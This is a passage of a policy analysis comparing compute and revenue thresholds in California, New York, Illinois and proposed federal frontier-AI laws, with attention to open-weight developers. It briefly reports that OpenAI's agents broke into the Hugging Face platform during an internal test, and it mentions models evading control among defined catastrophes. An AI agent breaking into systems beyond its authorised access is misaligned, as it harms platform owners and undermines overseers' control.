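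They also asked for a statement that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model, but the final text doesn't include one. The omission matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because developers don't have to control copies of their models held by others. However, an open-weight developer that learns of a disaster involving a modified copy may still have to report it.

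### New York's change of test

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with cost tests instead of a revenue test. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a "large developer" was one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. A model counted as a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

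At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the distillation clause reached far below the main threshold. It addressed the criticism that small models could inherit dangerous abilities from large ones. But the clause applied only to companies that also met the $100 million total, so it would mainly have covered the smaller versions that large laboratories make of their own models. It would not have covered a new company that spent $14 million on a single distilled model.

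Governor Kathy Hochul sought the changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. That version still contained the cost tests, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

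The amended definitions, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follow California's almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue test. They leave out distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments also dropped the June version's ban on developers releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was similar to the ban SB 1047 would have imposed. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, the figures BillTrack50 gives.

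Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new revenue test as narrowing the group of large developers. The test does exclude start-ups that spend heavily before they earn much, but it can also add companies with high revenue. Under the June version, as under SB 1047, a company just above the operation threshold might have fallen below the cost threshold and so not been covered. Under the amended law, the same company has the full duties if its revenue is high enough.

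New York also kept some requirements stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will run the scheme, and the department can issue binding rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements and help pay for the office.

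### Campaign money

The RAISE Act also became an election issue. In August 2025 a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national AI policy rather than a patchwork of state laws. Its first target, chosen that November, was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the Act in the New York Assembly.

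The announcement came five months after the legislature passed the bill, so it cannot have shaped the original text. It came about a month before Hochul signed the bill and may have added to the pressure on her, but the timing alone does not show that, and she could already use California's law as a model. The spending probably matters more as a warning to legislators in other states that sponsoring a compute trigger may bring a well-funded opponent into their next race.

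Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's bill in early July 2026, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state law that regulates AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classifies the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan.

### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same two tests as California and New York: 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It adds the independent audits that SB 1047 had required and California had removed from SB 53. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

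The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework. If the developer promised in its framework to test before release whether each model can help someone make pathogens, the auditor would check that it ran the test and acted on the result as promised. The auditor is not required to judge whether the test was a good one. A company could therefore make its audits easier by promising less, but its framework is public, so rivals, journalists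 and regulators could compare it with those of other companies.

The audit restores some of the compliance cost that SB 53's author had removed, but only for companies that can probably afford it. From January 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without doing both. This is closer to compulsory registration than anything in California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can seek them.

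The Illinois Senate's wording is less helpful than California's to companies that adapt other people's models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run, so the definition might cover a start-up that only fine-tunes a very large open model. A court could still read it as covering only the company's own computation, which would match the other two states.

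Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would instead have used a compute threshold to protect developers. Frontier developers would not have been liable for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided they met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. A victim could not have won by proving carelessness alone. The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations or cost over $100 million, so developers of the largest models would have gained a protection that smaller developers lacked. Critics who say that compute should not affect blame have as much reason to object to this bill as to SB 1047.

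### The same model from two companies

Suppose a start-up, Cedar, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing cost about $280 million, which its investors paid. Cedar's revenue last year was $20 million. Maple, a company with revenue of $50 billion, has an identical model. Both companies publish their weights in all three states in February 2028. Under each statute, making a model available for copying or modification is deployment, so uploading the weights triggers the duties that apply on release.

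| State | Both companies owe | Maple also owes |
|---|---|---|
| California | Short transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protection for whistleblowers | Published framework; summaries of risk assessments; regular summaries of internal risks; anonymous reporting channel for staff |
| New York | Short transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Framework and summaries as in California; disclosure statement; share of the regulator's costs |
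| Illinois | Short transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protection for whistleblowers | Framework and summaries as in California; disclosure statement and fee; yearly independent audit |

All three states also require a company to warn the authorities within 24 hours of discovering an incident that puts lives at imminent risk.

Cedar could probably write its transparency report in a day, because a model card with the same information is enough. It needs no one's permission to publish the weights, and no state requires it to recall copies. If a criminal later strips out the safeguards and uses the model to cause a catastrophe, Cedar must report the incident once it learns of it, and California's deadline doesn't begin until then. If Cedar fails to report, SB 53's civil penalties do not apply, because they cover only large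 developers.

The earlier versions of these laws would have been stricter on Cedar. SB 1047 would have imposed its full duties on the company, with a fine of up to $28 million for a first violation. The June version of the RAISE Act would have made it a large developer because it had spent more than $100 million on computing. The present laws therefore leave out most of what open-weight developers feared in 2024, at least for a company like Cedar. Maple has to write more documents and show more to auditors, but it too can publish its weights without accepting a new duty of care towards people harmed by strangers who use them.

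### Defining a start-up

a16z made its case on thresholds in a recorded conversation, a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, between Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the firm, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy. They spoke after California had passed SB 53 and while the New York bill was still pending. Their preference was to regulate harmful uses, which in their view would need no exemption for small companies. If legislators insisted on a threshold, they thought revenue the best available.

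Appenzeller called any fixed operation count a "time bomb". He said that a leading AI chip had gone from about 4 trillion operations a second to 4 quadrillion in ten years, a thousandfold gain. At the higher speed, one chip would need about 790 years to perform 10^26 operations. Another thousandfold gain would cut that to about nine and a half months, and a hobbyist might eventually do it at home. Faster chips do make a fixed threshold easier to reach, but it is doubtful that they will keep improving at this pace, because part of the past gain came from letting chips work with less precise numbers, which cannot continue indefinitely. If computation per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report, the same money will buy a thousand times as much computation in about 21 years.

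He also gave 10^23 as an example of a threshold, and Perault replied that this was the number in the EU AI Act and close to Biden's. The EU and the Biden administration both used 10^23 for narrower purposes, but the EU's threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, and Biden's general threshold was a thousand times higher.

Appenzeller argued that a start-up building on an open model often cannot know what the original developer spent on training, or whether to count it. This was a fair criticism of cost tests in general, but the revised definitions in California and New York largely deal with it by measuring the computing power the developer itself used. He also expected large companies to avoid thresholds by paying someone else to train a model. Simple outsourcing should not work, because the statutes also cover a person who has "initiated" the training and add together the revenue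 of companies under common control. A large company could still avoid the thresholds by adopting a model that an independent developer has already published.

Revenue is a clearer indicator than compute of whether a company can handle regulation. Appenzeller said a start-up may consist of seven engineers, for whom even an impact report is a major distraction. A company with $500 million in annual revenue usually has lawyers and accountants. Inflation will also bring smaller companies over a revenue threshold, but much more slowly than better chips will bring them over a compute threshold.

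### Firms that grow quickly

Appenzeller and Perault still objected to the revenue test. One company they knew of had reached $500 million in annualised revenue after about 15 months of sales, with only tens of employees. They argued that it would face the same compliance burden under California's law as Google or Microsoft, and that the fastest-growing start-ups are the most likely to challenge the leaders. Perault conceded that a legislator might reasonably answer that a company with that much money should hire a general counsel.

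The example is weaker than it looks because annualised revenue multiplies the latest month's revenue by twelve, while the statutes use actual revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that grew steadily from nothing to an annualised $500 million over 15 months would have earned only about $310 million in that time. It would not count as large until the January after a full calendar year with revenue above the threshold. It would also need to have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a company that earns $500 million selling an application built on someone else's model has no obligations under SB 53.

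The objection is stronger for a successful application company that is considering training its first very large model. The company already meets the revenue test, so crossing 10^26 operations would bring the full duties at once, including the Illinois audit. A compliance team costing $6 million a year would take about 1 per cent of $500 million in revenue. That expense alone is unlikely to stop the company, but it may find its small engineering team's time harder to spare than the money, and it could avoid the duties by renting a competitor's model. The revenue test could therefore discourage a few of the companies best placed to compete with the largest developers.

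### Lighter duties for an equally dangerous model

The California Chamber of Commerce, the CCIA and TechNet also objected to the revenue test. They argued, in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, that SB 53 should focus on the risk of the model and not the size of the developer. They quoted the warning about small companies in Newsom's expert report, including its example of DeepSeek. The large companies in such groups have an interest in seeing their smaller rivals covered, just as a16z has an interest in seeing them exempt.

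DeepSeek is a poor example of a developer exempted by the revenue test. Training its V3 model took only about a thirtieth of the operations in California's threshold, so removing the revenue test would not have brought it under the law. The example instead supports the older objection to compute triggers, that an operation count can miss models like V3.

Cedar is the better example because its model is as dangerous as Maple's, yet only Maple gives the public a framework and risk assessments. An attacker who downloads Cedar's model could do the same harm regardless of Cedar's revenue. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation might then be necessary.

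Supporters of the revenue test reply that it spares the developers least able to comply. The argument is strong for companies with little revenue and little other money, but few of them can reach 10^26 operations. Cedar spent $280 million on one training run, and the same compliance team would have added about 2 per cent to that. It could have afforded at least a published risk assessment. Revenue is a good measure of a company's resources once it has products to sell, but it understates what a laboratory funded by investors can spend. The June version of the RAISE Act measured such a laboratory's ability to pay more accurately than the amended law does.

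Another argument for the exemption is that newcomers keep the field competitive and that a mistake about their risk can be corrected later. Such a mistake can be corrected when the model is hosted. If Cedar had kept its weights private, California could extend the heavier duties to it next year, and Cedar could add safeguards. Because Cedar published the weights, later duties would affect only its next model. The exemption is therefore most valuable to open-weight start-ups, whose risks are also the hardest to correct for later if the state misjudges them.

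The states could narrow the gap while keeping the exemption, for instance by requiring every developer above 10^26 operations to publish a brief risk assessment and reserving audits for large ones. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour operation counts and revenue over tests of what a model can do.

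## The federal FRONTIER Act and the open-weight campaign of 2026

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would write the states' trigger of 10^26 operations into federal law and add heavier duties for the companies that spend the most on AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, the same month technology companies and start-ups published letters defending open weights. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, and the bill's supporters used the breach to argue for mandatory reporting.

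### The June order and the June draft

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Classified tests of cyber capability determine which models the order covers, regardless of how much computation went into the models.

This addresses the complaint that size is not risk, but a developer can no longer tell from its own records whether the order will cover its next model. Officials also need a way to choose which models to test first. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, has remarked that they may find no better threshold than 10^26, which fits his earlier view that the number was adequate for Biden's reporting order. A poor threshold does little damage when the reviews are voluntary, so Ball's point does not apply to a law with fines.

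Two days after the order, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It combined rules for frontier models with chapters on jobs, cybersecurity and research, and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that month that the draft was not likely to be the bill through which that Congress set AI policy. The July bill updates the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department, according to a press release from Trahan's office, copied in Capitol Releases' *What They’re Saying*.

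### Who the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model must be trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A company that spent $150 million on a model that only forecasts the weather would therefore have no obligations under the act, although SB 1047 would have covered the model.

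The sponsors changed the developer-size tests substantially between June and July.

| Tier | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $50 million in the previous year | More than 10^26 operations; no minimum revenue |
| Large | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months |
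| Very large | No such tier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, both over 36 months |

AI spending here means money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. The spending and revenue totals include affiliated companies.

The June test of $500 million matched the state laws and, like them, missed laboratories that spend investors' money before they earn much. A laboratory that earned $100 million a year and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would have been outside the large tier in June, but falls into it under H.R. 9925. A company that earned $600 million a year and spent only $400 million on AI over the same period would have been in the large tier in June, but is outside it under H.R. 9925.

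The new test still leaves a gap because a developer must meet both conditions. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would remain in the lowest tier. Open-weight developers are among the most likely to fit that description because they give away their main product.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for tying coverage to substantial investment in research and development. The upper tiers do this, but the lowest tier depends only on the operation count. The start-up Cedar, with its $280 million training run and $20 million in revenue, would therefore have some duties under the bill, although it would have had none under the June draft.

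### Thresholds that can only rise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise the operation count, the revenue figures or the spending figures by regulation, but could not lower any of them. The bill also gives no one the power to designate a model below 10^26 operations, whereas the European Commission can designate models below its own threshold.

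The power to raise the threshold addresses only part of the complaint that fixed thresholds become outdated. As chips get cheaper and smaller companies reach 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold to exclude them, but could not lower it if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous. The bill nevertheless lists advances in algorithmic efficiency among the factors to consider, which makes little sense for a power that only allows increases. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be able to help build a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass another law to cover its developer.

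Like the Illinois wording, the definition of a frontier developer may count the original training run against a company that only fine-tunes the model. This flaw matters more to people who build on open models. If a start-up used 10^22 operations to fine-tune a published model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, the total would be above the threshold, and the start-up might count as a frontier developer even though it did less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

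The ambiguity puts small companies at greater risk under the federal bill than under California's law. H.R. 9925 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, against frontier developers of any size, whereas California fines only large developers. Adding California's wording, which refers to the developer's own computation, would remove the ambiguity without changing what the sponsors seem to have intended.

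### An open-weight developer at $1 billion

Suppose the bill has been law for two years and Rowan, an invented company, has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the computation cost about $210 million. In the 36 months before 1 March, Rowan took in $120 million in revenue and spent $960 million on AI. It spends another $60 million in March, while the $15 million it spent in the oldest month drops out of the 36-month window. On 1 April its AI spending therefore totals $1.005 billion, and Rowan becomes a large frontier developer.

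| Duty | On 1 March | From 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes, with the risk assessments made under its framework |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Yes | Yes |
| No knowingly false statements in the transparency report | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements | No | By 30 June |
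| Yearly outside audit | No | Auditor hired by 30 June |
| Registration, with a fee and the names of major owners | No | By 30 June |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | No | Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees another schedule |

Rowan can publish its weights on either date without anyone's permission. To develop or release a frontier model as a large developer, it must first register by filing a statement and paying a fee. The bill gives officials no power to refuse registration on the grounds that they dislike open weights.

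A compliance team of 20 specialists would cost $6 million a year, a little under 2 per cent of Rowan's average annual AI spending but 15 per cent of its average annual revenue. Under the spending test, Rowan counts as a company that can afford the duties, which is reasonable as long as its investors keep paying. The 36-month totals are determined as of the first day of each month, so a company that cut its spending could drop back into the lower tier.

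The audit resembles the one in Illinois, which checks only whether a developer has followed its own framework. But under the federal bill, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not make the audit easy by promising very little.

If Rowan's three-year revenue exceeded $5 billion and its AI spending reached $10 billion, it would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, an outside assessor with a federal licence. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether Rowan's precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Rowan would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommendations, and the assessor would then have a week to judge that response.

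The newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warned that this part of the bill would act as a ban if too few assessors qualified. The text partly addresses this concern. The duty would not start until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first assessor with capacity to take on work, and a developer would not need the assessor's approval to release a model. But a company that entered the top tier later would have only 90 days to find an assessor. If every assessor were fully booked, the company could be fined up to $1 million a day for something it could not control. Legislators could remove that risk by suspending the duty whenever no assessor was available.

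### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to developers in every tier.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the Secretary decided there was no time. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis and last up to 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on a new finding.

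If Rowan received a provisional order on 1 May, it would have until 11 May to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof at the hearing and have 30 days to decide. The order would lapse by 15 June unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued that day would run until 13 September, so Rowan could lose 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order. The best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, so a suspension of that length could leave a leading open model out of date even if Rowan eventually won.

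Rowan could ask a federal court in Washington to set aside the final order, but generally not the provisional one. The court could do so only on limited grounds, such as that the order was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

The section also protects developers, because it would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In a commentary on the June draft, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had argued that Congress should replace the government's ad hoc action against an AI company, which had given the company no due process. The bill's deadlines and hearings partly address this concern, although 45 days without ordinary court review is a long time in this industry.

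### Whether officials could use the bill against open release

An open-weight developer's obvious worry is that a regulator hostile to open release could use these powers to stop it. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), concentrates on other faults, objecting to the bill's preemption of state safeguards and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers. We therefore have to test the worry about open weights against the bill's text, which gives such a regulator four possible ways to block open release.

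The first is the definition of a substantial modification, which covers a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as "releasing a model weight". If Rowan had offered its model only as a hosted service and then published the weights, it would probably have to publish a new transparency report. In the top tier, the Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment. Neither step would require Rowan to ask permission. The classification is also hard to fault, since the developer cannot undo the release.

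The bill's incident-reporting rules are less carefully drafted. They count unauthorised "modification" of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. A licence such as Apache 2.0 authorises almost any modification, but if a licence forbids removing safeguards, every copy from which a stranger removes them might count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning about it. That reading would produce thousands of useless reports, and the drafters were probably thinking of hackers. The bill's cybersecurity rules refer to protecting "nonpublic model weights", so the drafters plainly assumed that developers may lawfully publish other weights.

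The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for safety frameworks pose a more serious risk to open weights. A framework must explain how the developer decides whether to release a model, and large developers must comply with their frameworks. An official who wanted to discourage open weights might require every framework to provide for monitoring users or withdrawing a model after release, which no open-weight developer can do. The bill does not expressly rule out such a requirement, though it would have to go through public comment, and a developer could argue in court that it exceeded the power Congress had granted. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that the requirements may not prohibit publishing weights as such would settle the matter.

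Emergency orders are the most direct route. The Secretary could restrict a model's release "through particular means or channels of access", so an order could allow Rowan to host its model but not to publish the weights. The word "imminent" is supposed to prevent abuse, but it is weakly drafted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the catastrophe can be some way off. A determined Secretary could apply it to many highly capable models.

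A possible catastrophe counts only if the model would contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving weapons help that is not publicly available, by committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The July text added two exclusions to the June draft, for harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially, and for information that people can already find elsewhere.

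The second exclusion is narrower than open-weight developers would like, because the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model. If Rowan's weights gave the same dangerous instructions as an open model that anybody could already download, Rowan could not rely on this exclusion. It could still argue that the help was "publicly available" within the main definition. The two phrases support different answers on whether to judge a release by its total danger or only by what it adds, a question that has mattered since the Commerce Department's 2024 report on open weights.

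An order to keep weights private would also raise the First Amendment question that Biden's reporting order did not. The bill lets developers challenge the emergency section itself as unconstitutional at any time. It is less clear whether Rowan could argue, before a final order, that a particular provisional order was censorship before publication.

An emergency order would achieve much less once the weights were public. It would automatically extend to fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, and to models later trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. That last group might include a website that kept distributing the weights for Rowan, but probably not a researcher who had downloaded a copy and worked on it independently. A Secretary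 who is unsure about a model would therefore have a reason to act before its weights are published.

Most open-weight developers would thus need to fear only a regulator willing to stretch the emergency power, or the rules on frameworks, against a model above 10^26 operations. No official could use the bill against them below that threshold. The bill also leaves researchers some room, because giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Trahan credits Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that now supports the bill, with criticisms that improved the draft.

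### The July letters and the question of Chinese models

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies argued for open weights in a letter that July, and Y Combinator and a group of start-ups did so in another. The large companies' warning against premature restrictions could apply to a ban on Chinese models or to duties triggered by compute, which are quite different policies.

A ban would depend on where a model came from, regardless of its size or whether anyone had found it dangerous. American start-ups would lose Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, which they can now download and build on. Many could not afford to train a replacement, so they have a direct interest in opposing the ban.

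H.R. 9925 does not ban Chinese models. It applies to any developer in American or foreign commerce whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train, wherever the developer is based. Kimi K3 probably took no more than about a fifth of that number, so Moonshot, its developer, would not even have to publish a transparency report. A start-up using K3 would have no duties under the bill either. The government could still ban Chinese models on other grounds, such as espionage, because the bill's limit on other federal action covers only imminent catastrophic risk.

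The argument that start-ups need Chinese weights is therefore a good one against a ban, but it is almost irrelevant to this bill. A compute trigger could affect those start-ups only if it led a developer to keep a future model private. Nvidia and Microsoft sell chips and cloud computing to people who run open models, so they would lose business under either policy, but much more from a ban on models already in use.

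Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the open-weight campaign in July, and on 30 November he published an outline of the law he wants. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent safety tests with government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

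Amodei's plan would go further than H.R. 9925, which lets a developer release a model without passing a test unless the Secretary intervenes. The difference matters most for open weights, because testing them after publication cannot keep them from anyone. People who think a future open model could cause a catastrophe have good reason to prefer Amodei's plan. But it would require every covered developer to get a favourable result before release, even if the model turned out to be harmless, and a slow or hostile tester would have far more power over open release than the Secretary would have under the bill. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because open models compete with its hosted ones.

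### State laws and Trahan's November outline

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no three-year limit. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as negligence.

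The preemption might reach further than the federal duties. A state could not require incident reports from "an AI developer" of any size, even though the federal reporting duty starts at 10^26 operations. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations might therefore not have to report incidents to anyone. The result is less certain for disclosure and audits, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers only to frontier models, so a state might argue that it could still regulate smaller ones.

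Trahan published a new outline on 19 November that would turn this ceiling into a floor, overriding only state laws that protect the public less than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might proceed without him. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

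A floor would weaken the bill's appeal to companies that want a single national rule. Under H.R. 9925 as introduced, a company with revenue of $600 million a year and only $400 million of AI spending over three years would be free of Illinois's yearly audit if it had trained a model above 10^26 operations, and it would face no federal audit. Under the outline, Illinois could presumably keep its audit. Open-weight developers could also be subject to a future state law on releasing weights if it counted as more protective. The outline does not settle how a court would compare two laws when one has a shorter reporting deadline and the other a wider audit.

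### Congress after the election

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. This result does not show what they thought of compute thresholds, and many may have been thinking of the data centres.

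H.R. 9925 will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. By mid-September, Saxena had counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee, none of which had reached the House floor. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), predicts that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier models but describes the rules' scope and timing as uncertain under a divided government. Democrats alone do not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto.

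The president's view of the 10^26 trigger in federal law is hard to infer from his administration's record. In February the White House called a Utah bill with the same compute threshold "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But its general opposition to state rules for AI developers could explain that.

Democrats also have a rival proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not use an operation count. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to keep the ability to shut those systems down.

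Lieu's bill would bring back the shutdown problem that open-weight developers fought over in California. The bill would not cover a company that gave away its weights and earned little from the model. It might cover one that earned $500 million from a hosted version and also published the weights. That company could shut down the model on its own servers but not on other people's. Whether that would be enough to comply would depend on how the Department of Homeland Security, which would write the detailed rules, defined the system to be shut down.
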